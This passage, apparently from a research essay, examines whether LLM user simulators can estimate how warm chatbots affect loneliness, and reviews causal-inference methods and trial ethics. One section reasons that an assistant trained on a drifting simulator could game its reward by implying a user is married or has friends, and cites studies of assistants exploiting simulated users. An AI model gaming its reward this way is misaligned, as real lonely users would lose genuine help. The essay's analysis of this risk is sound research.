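An estimate can also be stable and wrong because the repair tries to equalise only P(X | A, L), the mix of people in the two arms, and leaves the other factor in the formula unchanged. If the simulator is wrong about how a given person responds to warmth, even a perfectly balanced comparison will reproduce the error. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) makes the related point that simulated experiments tend to recover effects in the population the model generates, and these may differ from the effects on people.

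Checking for this requires results from real people, and Lin and colleagues had none for their treatments. They didn't, for example, recruit readers and give half of them an assistant that praised *There There* and the other half one that criticised it. Their experiments show that the arms differed and often became more alike, but not that the final estimates were closer to the truth than the first ones, which is what a developer would want from a repair. Lin and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They say that their work concerns whether a simulated comparison is fair, not whether its results carry over to people, and that stability doesn't guarantee the absence of bias.

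Some evidence suggests that simulations can be useful without a repair. Gui and Toubia cite a comparison with 70 American studies in which GPT-4's predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, although the predictions were too large on average. Such a high correlation would be surprising if user drift usually changed the order of effects. But those studies are more like a survey with a leading statement than a month of conversations with a chatbot. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* warns that the conditions for trusting such predictions are less plausible the more a new treatment differs from past experiments, and that nobody can verify those conditions in advance.

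The draw in step 3 has a smaller flaw, which is that it can give the wrong mix of users. Lin and colleagues draw equally from both arms to match a real trial that assigns the two treatments with equal probability, but random assignment doesn't affect who joins the trial. In the loneliness example, 30% of users in each arm of a real trial would be lonely, while the equal draw would give 36%. The developer could avoid this by asking about the traits before the assistant says anything, when no treatment can influence the answers.

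All six models were general-purpose models prompted to play a user. Developers could run the same negative controls on UserLM to test whether a log-trained simulator drifts less, as the earlier argument about chat logs implies.

### The same check for loneliness

A developer who wants to know whether warm replies make people lonelier could use almost the same design. Each persona would talk many times to a warm assistant and many times to a plain one. After the first conversation, the developer would ask the simulated users about their lives before the chat, and only then ask for any forecast.

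Race and citizenship would be poor negative controls for loneliness. *Risk factors for loneliness*, a review of research from Europe and North America, concludes that demographic factors often have only a weak link with loneliness, which becomes negligible after accounting for other factors, while having a partner matters more. El-Osta, Al-Ammouri and colleagues (2026), in *Factors associated with loneliness and social capital in a large volunteer sample*, surveyed 135,725 adults in England. After adjustment for other characteristics, people with nine or more friends had about 91% lower odds of being in a more severe category of loneliness on one of the survey's two scales. The participants were volunteers and the survey can't show what causes loneliness, but a negative control only needs to be related to loneliness.

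These are some possible questions:

| Question after the chat | Could the chat change a real person's answer? | Link with loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Are you a citizen? | No | Probably weak |
| Are you married? | No | Fairly strong |
| How many close friends did you have three months ago? | Hardly | Strong |
| Had you used a companion app before today? | No | Plausible, because of selection into use |
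| How lonely were you last week? | A little, if the chat affects how they remember it | Baseline loneliness itself |
| How lonely are you now? | Yes | Not a negative control |

The question about last week is the most informative, but its results are the easiest to dispute, because a real person who has just had a comforting conversation might remember the week as less lonely than it was. The question about marriage avoids this problem, since one conversation can't change whether somebody is married. If simulated users are married more often after talking to the plain assistant, and the gap is larger than chance would produce, the simulator has changed who they are.

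A small difference in marriage rates could hide a large difference in loneliness. Suppose that 30% of lonely people and 60% of others are married. If baseline loneliness differs by 0.53 between the arms, as in the earlier example, the marriage rate would differ by only about 0.16. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, warn that a slight bias in the control can accompany a substantial bias in the outcome, and that no sample can prove that the bias is zero.

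Bots and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance what counts as a null result. In the invented example, users who begin lonely have a 60-point higher risk of later loneliness than the others, so a distance of 0.53 in baseline loneliness produces a bias of about 32 points. To keep the bias below 1 point, which seems reasonable when the effect in question is 5 points, researchers would have to count only a distance below 0.017 as null. Measuring a difference that small takes roughly 6,000 simulated conversations in each arm, if they are independent. A simulator can produce that many, but a check with 50 conversations would be almost useless.

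The developer should also record which arm is lonelier, because the TVD measures only the size of the difference, not its direction. If the simulated users who got warm replies were lonelier to begin with, a forecast that warmth is harmful is suspect, while a forecast that it helps is more credible because it would have appeared despite the bias.

If the check fails, the developer can try adding traits to the persona, such as the number of close friends, the date of the last house move and previous use of companion apps. At least one strong negative control should stay out of the persona. If the prompt says the user is married, for example, asking about marriage tests only whether the simulator can repeat the prompt.

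### Training an assistant against a simulator that drifts

User drift does more damage if a developer trains an assistant on the simulator's forecasts. Developers already train assistants on simulated users' satisfaction ratings. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, training on these ratings worked about as well as using separate models as judges and took less than half the computation, so other developers have a reason to adopt the method. A developer could then replace the ratings with a forecast of the user's loneliness a month later.

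The following is reasoning, not an experimental result. Suppose the assistant gets a higher reward when the simulated user expects to be less lonely. A user writes that it is Friday and he has nothing planned for dinner. One reply suggests an easy pasta dish and asks how his week went. Another suggests the same dish and adds that it will be a hit with his wife and friends. The second reply makes sense only if he has a wife and friends, so the simulator models a user who has both and predicts that he won't be lonely next month. This raises the assistant's reward and makes it more likely to mention friends in future. If a real user lives alone, the second reply gives him a recipe but also reminds him that he is eating by himself.

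This can happen without the assistant intending it, because training strengthens whatever replies score well. A reply can score well either by helping the user or by implying that he was never lonely. The second is often easier, because a single sentence can imply that a simulated user is happily married. In the invented example, training on the simulator's forecasts would push the assistant towards plain replies, and users would lose the 5-point benefit of warmth.

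A drifting simulator lets the assistant change the facts that determine its reward. The shopping simulation in *RLHS* doesn't have this weakness, because the assistant can't alter the products.

Searching through more replies makes the problem worse. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate replies whose true effects on loneliness have a standard deviation of 1 point, while user drift adds an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The reply with the best forecast would appear to lower loneliness by about 16.5 points, but its true benefit would average about 0.6 points. Running the simulator more times wouldn't average out the drift error, because it is consistent for each reply.

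Assistants learn to exploit simulated users in other ways. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained an assistant with a simulated user whose messages varied little. The assistant's training reward kept rising, but its performance with a different model playing the user rose at first and then fell. Training with a more varied simulated user largely prevented this. Suh and colleagues also found that an assistant they trained against a role-playing model earned higher rewards with that model, but real people liked it no better than the original. Neither experiment measured user drift, and more varied users might not prevent it, because the same sentence could lead the simulator to portray many different men as married.

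Negative controls could give a developer some warning. The developer could run the same personas with the assistant before and after training, and ask them whether they are married and how many friends they had before the chat. If the share who are married rises from 40% to 55% while forecast loneliness falls, at least part of the improvement comes from simulating users with different lives.

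## Ways to give a simulator's predictions causal meaning

Nobody can check the claim that warm chatbots reduce loneliness until somebody says which replies the claim is about, what they are compared with, who receives them and when their loneliness is measured. The earlier invented example of 1,000 users supports a claim of the right form. If the assistant is warm to these users for a month, 23% of them will be lonely at the end, compared with 28% if it is plain. With π₁ and π₀ for the two manners, G for the group of users and Y for loneliness a month later, the claim is:

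E[Y | do(π₁), G] − E[Y | do(π₀), G] = −5 percentage points

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) ask anyone who assesses slow harms for similar detail, including the outcome, duration and baseline. The claim should also specify whether people choose how long they talk, since warmth may work partly by prolonging conversations.

A simulator's prediction of whether a user will be lonely next month provides only one of the two terms needed to calculate a causal effect, and it may be the observational version of that term. Developers can get closer to the causal effect in several ways, which differ mainly in the assumptions they require in place of random assignment.

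### Averaging over baseline loneliness

The averaging that gave the right answer in the invented example also works on real records, provided that they include whatever influenced both the replies and the outcome. A developer could do it with a simulator as follows:

1. Ask real users about their loneliness, friends, recent moves and past use of companion apps before the treatment begins.
2. Fine-tune the simulator on records that link these answers to the conversations and to later loneliness.
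3. Run every real user's profile with both the warm and the plain assistant.
4. Average the forecasts for each assistant, counting each profile as often as it occurs among real users.

The mix of profiles comes from the survey, so it is the same in both arms. User drift can still change whatever the profiles leave out.

The effect of replies is harder to estimate over a month of conversations, because loneliness at week two depends on earlier replies and also influences later ones. Suppose that, of the users who begin lonely, 60% are still lonely after two weeks of warm replies and 70% after two weeks of plain ones. From then on, the replies make no difference, and 80% of those lonely at week two are lonely at week four, compared with 20% of the others. Warm replies therefore lower loneliness at week four from 62% to 56%. But an analyst who compares people with the same loneliness at week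 two will find no effect, because warm replies reduce loneliness at week four only by reducing it at week two.

The statistician James Robins solved this problem in 1986 with what is now called the *g-formula*. With a₁ and a₂ for the treatment in each fortnight, and l₁ and l₂ for loneliness at the start of each, it is:

P(Y | do(a₁, a₂)) = Σ P(Y | l₁, a₁, l₂, a₂) × P(l₂ | l₁, a₁) × P(l₁)

The sum runs over all values of l₁ and l₂. The formula lets loneliness at week two respond to the earlier replies instead of holding it fixed. Simulators suit this calculation because they generate each step from the ones before it.

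The method assumes that the recorded history includes every common cause of the treatment and the outcome, and that users with each kind of history sometimes got each treatment. As with chat logs, the first assumption is far easier to defend when the treatment is the assistant's replies than when it is hours of use, provided the history includes all the information the assistant had when it replied.

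### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

A developer who can't measure every common cause can calculate how strong an unmeasured one would have to be to explain the result away. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed the *E-value* for this in 2017. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the original example, where warmth has no effect, 47.9% of users are lonely after warm replies and 15.8% after plain ones. The risk ratio is 3.03 and the E-value is about 5.5. A hidden factor could explain the whole ratio if it had a risk ratio of 5.5 with both warm replies and later loneliness. If one of these two risk ratios were lower, the other would have to be higher, and neither could be below 3.03.

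Few factors have associations as strong as an E-value of 5.5 requires, but baseline loneliness does in this example. It is 6.5 times as common among people who got warm replies (63% against just under 10%), and it multiplies the risk of later loneliness by seven (70% against 10%). The E-value doesn't indicate whether such a factor exists, and here an obvious candidate is the outcome itself, measured a month earlier.

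Adjusting for baseline loneliness usually shrinks the effect, so a weaker factor could explain what remains. In the version of the example where warmth helps, the adjusted risks are 23% and 28%. For a protective effect, the formula uses the larger risk divided by the smaller, here 1.22, which gives an E-value of 1.7. A recent break-up could easily be that strongly related to both the replies and later loneliness, unless the recorded conversation accounts for its link with the replies.

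The E-value covers only unmeasured confounding. It doesn't account for dropout, errors in the questionnaire, or a simulator that wrongly predicts how people respond to warmth.

### Reweighting old conversations

Developers can also use old conversations to estimate how a new assistant would affect people, by giving more weight to the conversations that the new assistant would have been more likely to produce. Suppose the old assistant answered 25% of ordinary messages warmly and the new one would answer 50% of them warmly. Each logged conversation with a warm reply then counts double, and each with a plain reply counts two-thirds. For a longer conversation, the weight is the product over all the replies:

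w = Π P(new assistant sends reply t | conversation so far) / P(old assistant sends reply t | conversation so far)

The developer then compares the weighted average of later loneliness with the ordinary average. The developer doesn't need to know who was lonely at the start. The comparison also includes any effect warmth has by making people talk for longer, because it weights only the assistant's choices and treats the users' choices as part of their response. The developer needs the exact probabilities with which the old assistant sent its replies, everything that influenced those probabilities, and a later loneliness score for each user.

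The products quickly become very large. If the new assistant is 1.5 times as likely to send each of 20 replies, the weight is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. A single conversation from one person's bad month would then count as much as 3,300 conversations with a weight of 1.

Suppose each reply in a 20-reply conversation has a ratio of either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average weight is 1, as it should be, but the average squared weight is 1.25²⁰, or about 87. Weighting would therefore make a log of 100,000 conversations about as informative as 1,150 unweighted ones. A user who has 20 such conversations in a month receives 400 replies, and the corresponding divisor, 1.25⁴⁰⁰, has 39 digits, which is too large for any log to make up for.

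Even a ratio of 1.5 per reply is optimistic. Language models generate replies token by token, and the ratios multiply, so a reply of 100 tokens with a ratio of 1.05 each has a ratio of about 130. Classifying replies as warm or plain and using the probability of each class makes the ratios smaller, but treats all warm replies as interchangeable. Capping the weights also helps, but it pulls the estimate towards what happened with the old assistant.

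A developer can combine the two approaches by starting with the simulator's forecasts and using the weights to correct their average error. The result is right in large samples if either the forecasts or the reply probabilities are right, a property called double robustness. The weights can still become very large, so in practice the method works best for small changes to a few replies, which are also the changes least likely to affect anyone's loneliness a month later.

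### Randomising the assistant and holding back some arms

The most direct approach is to randomly assign consenting users to assistants that behave differently, train a simulator on some of the groups, and test whether it can predict the others. The assignment should be by person rather than by reply, because if each reply were warm or plain at random, only about one in a million 20-reply conversations would be warm throughout.

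A developer could test a simulator with data from the trial that steered a model to five levels of warmth, training it on four levels and holding back λ = 0.5, where attachment peaked. A simulator that only interpolated linearly between the unsteered and the warmest versions would miss the peak.

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 survey experiments and fine-tuned two open models to predict individual answers. On experiments left out of training, the fine-tuned model's predicted answers were 26% closer to the real distribution than the untuned model's. When the model was trained on some conditions of an experiment and tested on the rest, the improvement was 71%.

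The larger figure is encouraging but, like the measure of error in the pricing study, it compares answers within each condition, not the differences between conditions. A model could score well while predicting no treatment effect, by repeating the average answer from the conditions it had seen. For loneliness, the developer should score the predicted difference between conditions and compare its accuracy with that of a forecast of no effect.

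*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* shows that a prompt can make simulated answers more realistic while making estimates of treatment effects less accurate. Li and Ji had three models simulate 59,508 people in 62 countries who took part in an experiment on climate messages. They chose prompts by how well the simulated answers matched the control group's, as a developer without trial results would have to. The best-matching prompt, which included examples from similar people, increased the error in the estimated treatment effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome, in one case from 8 to 44 percentage points.

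Holding back one arm of an experiment also tests a simulator only on treatments like those it was trained on. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, found that models predicting behaviour from descriptions of experiments could fail badly under new conditions, sometimes reversing the true relationship, and that standard validation missed these failures. Training an assistant against a simulator is likely to create such conditions, because the assistant keeps changing in whatever direction the simulator rewards.

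Measuring the true effect in the held-back arm is also difficult. With about 400 people per version, as in the steering trial, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 0.07 standard deviations before adjustment for baseline scores. Effects on loneliness may well be smaller than that, so the developer may not be able to tell a good simulator from one that always predicts zero. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 20,000 people per version.

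### Correcting the simulator with a small trial

A small trial can correct a simulator's average error even if the simulator is badly biased. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe several such methods, including *prediction-powered inference*. Applied to the difference between two arms, it is:

corrected effect = human effect − λ × (simulated effect in the trial − simulated effect in a large sample)

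For the first simulated effect, the simulator predicts each real participant's outcome in the arm they were assigned to. For the second, it does the same for many more people from the same population who don't take part in the trial. The number λ, unrelated to the λ of the steering trial, controls how much weight the simulator's predictions get.

Suppose a trial of 400 people finds that the warm assistant reduces loneliness by 6 points. The simulator predicts a 10-point reduction for the same 400 people and an 8-point reduction for 100,000 others. The 2-point difference suggests that, by chance, the warm arm got people who were less likely to be lonely anyway. With λ = 1, we subtract the full difference, which leaves a corrected reduction of 4 points. If the simulator overestimated the reduction by 5 points in both samples, the errors would cancel and the correction would still be 2 points.

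The method assumes that both samples come from the same population, or that the developer can reweight one to match the other, and that the simulator wasn't trained on the trial's results. If the predictions are useless, the best λ is close to zero and the estimate is just the human trial's.

With the best λ and an unlimited supply of predictions, a trial of n people becomes about as precise as one of n / (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes within each arm. The loneliness questionnaire from the first day is already a very good predictor. If its correlation with later loneliness is 0.75, adjusting for it alone makes the trial as precise as one with about 2.3 times as many participants. A simulator that raised the correlation to 0.78 would add the equivalent of only about 12% more participants. Hullman and colleagues report that gains in precision have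 been modest so far.

A simulator is more likely to help if it can use information that a questionnaire lacks. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) notes that language models can make predictions from text, which ordinary regressions handle poorly in small trials. In a loneliness trial, the text might be what participants wrote about their week before they were randomly assigned to a group. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) describes a similar method that remains valid when the model's predictions are biased. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out when such methods improve precision and offer software for dividing a budget between human participants and model predictions.

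Correcting a simulator's average forecast doesn't make each forecast causal. Suppose a simulator predicts that one reply lowers loneliness by 5 points and another raises it by 5, when the truth is the reverse. Its average error is zero, so a correction based on a trial that gave people an equal mix of the two replies would leave both forecasts unchanged. An assistant trained on them would learn to send the reply that increases loneliness. The corrected average can help a developer choose between the two versions of the assistant in the trial, but it isn't a reliable reward for other replies.

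### Outages and retired models

When a chatbot has an outage, people lose access for reasons unrelated to how lonely they are. A researcher who already surveys users every evening could compare the change in loneliness in an affected region with the change in an unaffected one. Yuan and colleagues used the same method, difference-in-differences, on Reddit posts, but in an outage users don't choose the treatment date.

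The comparison assumes that loneliness would have changed equally in both regions without the outage, and that the outage affected loneliness only by removing the chatbot. The second assumption is doubtful, because people who lose a service mid-conversation may be annoyed, and annoyance can affect how they answer other questions. Some will also switch to a competing chatbot, which makes the effect of losing access look smaller.

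Chatbot outages also tend to last hours, while friendships take weeks to change. An outage can therefore show whether people miss the chatbot that day, but it gives little evidence of whether they would see more of their friends without it.

Retiring a model has a lasting effect and may change the assistant's manner without changing users' access to it. If a company replaces a warm model with a plainer one on a fixed date, a researcher can compare its users with those of a service that didn't change. But the new model will probably also differ in ability, memory and reply length, and users may have heard about the change weeks earlier.

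*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study in which Replika users reported intense feelings of loss after the company abruptly altered or ended their relationship with the chatbot. If loneliness rose after such a change, the loss itself could be the cause, so the rise would not show that the warm version had been protecting users, who might have been no lonelier if they had never used it.

Model retirements are still useful for testing a simulator. A developer could ask it to predict how users' messages and loneliness will change after a planned retirement, then compare the forecast with what happens. A developer who controls the date could do better by moving randomly chosen users to the new model a month early. Comparing them with users still on the old model would be a randomised trial of the two models, although grief over losing the old model would still affect the result.

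### Short-term signs of a delayed effect

Developers would find it hard to improve an assistant if they had to wait six months for every result, so they will want an earlier measurement that can stand in for loneliness at six months. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang combine several such measurements, called surrogates, into a *surrogate index*. The researcher uses existing records to predict the later outcome from the surrogates, then runs a short trial to measure how the treatment changes the surrogates, and therefore the prediction.

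Suppose that, in existing records, 15% of people who see friends every week are lonely six months later, compared with 40% of people who don't. In a two-week trial, 54% of users see friends weekly with a warm assistant and 50% with a plain one. Combining these figures gives predicted six-month loneliness rates of 26.5% with the warm assistant and 27.5% with the plain one, a benefit of 1 percentage point.

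This calculation is correct only if the treatment affects later loneliness entirely through the surrogates. Suppose the warm assistant also makes people 2 points more likely to be lonely at any given amount of contact, perhaps because their friends seem less attentive by comparison. Its true effect is then an increase of 1 point, and the surrogate estimate has the wrong sign even if the trial was run perfectly.

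The relation between the surrogates and the outcome must also be free of confounding. People with good health and a happy marriage may see more friends and also be less lonely, so an extra visit prompted by a chatbot might not produce the full 25-point difference. Finally, the relation between contact and loneliness must be the same in the old records as in the trial, which may not be true of records from before people used chatbots for company.

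How a person feels right after a chat is a poor surrogate. In the week-long companion study, the relief had gone by the next session, and in the steering trial people liked the warmer versions more but showed no detectable gain in social health. Loneliness after two weeks is a better candidate, especially when measured alongside contact with friends and dependence on the chatbot. Even these measures could miss slower changes, such as a friendship that lapses over a year.

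Developers can test an index by following some trials to the end. If it accurately predicted the six-month effects of ten different assistants, they would have some reason to trust it for an eleventh assistant of the same kind. One successful prediction would be much weaker evidence, especially if the true effect was close to zero.

### How well models forecast real experiments

Gui and Toubia cite a comparison of GPT-4's predictions with the results of 70 American studies. It comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. GPT-4 simulated representative samples of Americans, and its predictions of 476 effects correlated at 0.85 with the real effects. The predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

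The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 people. The correlation remained high for studies that weren't public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization can't explain all of it. The predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology. Combining the model's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than either alone.

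The correlation was lower in a second set of 15 megastudies, which compare many treatments for the same outcome. This result may be more relevant to a developer choosing between similar assistants. A model can get a high correlation across 70 different topics partly by recognising which kinds of experiment have large effects, but choosing between two sympathetic replies to the same sad message requires much finer distinctions.

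Other comparisons are mixed. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with three models. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, but the effects were two to three times as large as in people, and the models did worse on socially sensitive topics. Hullman and colleagues add that, depending on the model, up to 83% of effects that were not significant in people were significant in the simulation. This is a serious problem for research on loneliness, where changing a chatbot's manner may often have very little effect.

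Predicting behaviour outside surveys may be harder. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) proposed a method for experiments in real settings. According to *The AI interviewer*, the method was about 78% accurate on 276 of them. But Li and Ji found larger errors for actions than for attitudes in their climate experiment. Averaged over all outcomes, the models missed the real effects by about 9 points, roughly twice the error of two simple regressions.

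One reason is that the models made people too consistent. Belief in climate change correlated with environmental action at only 0.11 among real people, but at 0.39 to 0.75 among people simulated by GPT-4o-mini, depending on the prompt. A loneliness simulator with the same fault might predict that a user who feels encouraged to phone a friend will do so. The three models were small and are now old, so current ones may do better, but that would need to be tested.

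No published study appears to have tested a simulator against effects on loneliness or dependence measured in a randomised trial. In *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*, Tamai and Dan (2026) simulated students who consult chatbots with different styles. A language model updated each student's sociability and dependence on AI after every exchange. They found that the label for a student's type influenced these updates, and that some outcomes followed from rules built into the simulation. *PSI-Bench* (2026) compares the behaviour of simulated depression patients with that of real ones, which tests realism but not the effect of a treatment.

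Researchers could run the missing test with existing trials. The experiment in which people gave up ChatGPT ran from May to July 2026, so its results can't be in the training data of a model whose data ended before then. The steering trial would be a harder test for any model that wasn't trained on its findings. A good simulator should forecast that warmer versions increase separation distress by about 6 points on a 100-point scale but leave social health almost unchanged. A simulator that had learned only that companions are good or bad for people would probably get one of those two effects wrong.

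### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A simulator could pass such a test and still fail when the assistant changes, because it learned the wrong reasons for people's responses. Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, argue that matching people's answers is therefore not enough. In a study unrelated to loneliness, they asked 94 Indian women how likely they were to buy each of three sunscreens, and why. For each explanation, a language model then coded seven kinds of reason, such as price or trust in the evidence, as supporting the purchase, opposing it or not mentioned.

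The real reasons were informative. A regression that used only the women's characteristics and the product's features missed their ratings by an average of 0.86 points on a five-point scale. Adding their reasons reduced the error to 0.63. Pandey and Jajoo then replaced the real reasons with simulated ones. In 30 difficult cases, the same regression had these errors:

| Reasons given to the regression | Average error |
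|---|---|
| The woman's own | 1.28 |
| None | 1.76 |
| Another woman's, at random | 1.85 |
| Simulated | 2.28 |

The simulated reasons were worse than no reasons. The model often repeated the product's selling points, even for women who had rejected the product because of them. For example, one woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin, but a simulator might list the natural ingredients as a reason for her to buy the product.

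The study is small, and its 30 cases were chosen because they were hard. The women explained their ratings after giving them, so the explanations may be partly rationalisations, and Pandey and Jajoo don't claim that the reasons caused the ratings.

The same mistake would matter a great deal for loneliness. Suppose one simulator predicts that a warm assistant will help a widower because it encourages him to rejoin his choir, and another predicts the same improvement because the assistant says it cares about him. Both predictions could match the results of a trial. If the developer then removes the encouragement to see other people but keeps the affection, only the first simulator would predict that the benefit disappears. A simulator that repeats the assistant's own selling points would tend to attribute the benefit to the affection.

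Developers can ask real participants why they felt better or worse and compare their answers with the simulated ones, but people often don't know why their feelings changed. Randomising the suspected cause gives more convincing evidence. In one arm of a trial, the chatbot could be affectionate without encouraging users to see people, and in another it could encourage them to see people without being affectionate.

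### Trials with lonely people

Most of these methods eventually need a trial, and the people whose results matter most are the hardest to study safely. Researchers need about 12,500 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between two assistants. Adjusting for a baseline score with a correlation of 0.75 reduces this to about 5,500. At an assumed $100 per person, one comparison would then cost $550,000. If all 5,500 must come from the loneliest tenth of the population, researchers would also have to screen at least 55,000 people.

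A trial must include lonely people to measure how the assistant affects them, even though leaving them out would be cheaper and seem safer. Developers already change the manner of their assistants for millions of users at once, including lonely ones, usually without measuring loneliness. Comparing two versions that the developer would be willing to release adds little risk beyond that of these routine changes, and it could prevent the worse version from reaching everyone.

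That argument doesn't justify every trial. The warmest assistants in the steering trial made people sadder about their conversations ending, which might be much harder for someone with no other company. Taking a companion away from such a person for two weeks could also be cruel. Researchers can reduce these risks by letting participants leave at any time without losing their payment, letting them keep the assistant afterwards or give it up gradually, and having clinicians contact anyone who gets much worse. It would be hard to defend a payment large enough to persuade a reluctant person to give up their only company.

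Mitchell and colleagues call for safeguards against manipulation in such experiments and for strict protection of what participants disclose. They also note that people may talk differently when they know they are being recorded. Secret trials would avoid this, but asking for consent first is especially important when lonely people are talking about their private lives. Researchers can tell participants that the assistant's manner will vary without saying which version each person has.

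Even a careful trial can miss rare harms. If a warm assistant seriously harms one user in 1,000, a trial with 1,000 people in the warm arm has a 37% chance of including nobody who is harmed. A developer would still have to watch for such cases after release.

Simulators can make trials cheaper and safer by helping developers choose which versions of an assistant to test on people. A developer could simulate 50 versions, discard those that behave badly and test two or three of the rest. Developers can fix some behaviour without first running a trial on people, such as an assistant telling a simulated user that his delusion is true. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) tested assistants with 30 simulated users who were distressed or deluded, based on 40 documented cases. It leaves the question of whether particular responses would worsen a real person's psychosis to studies with clinical oversight.
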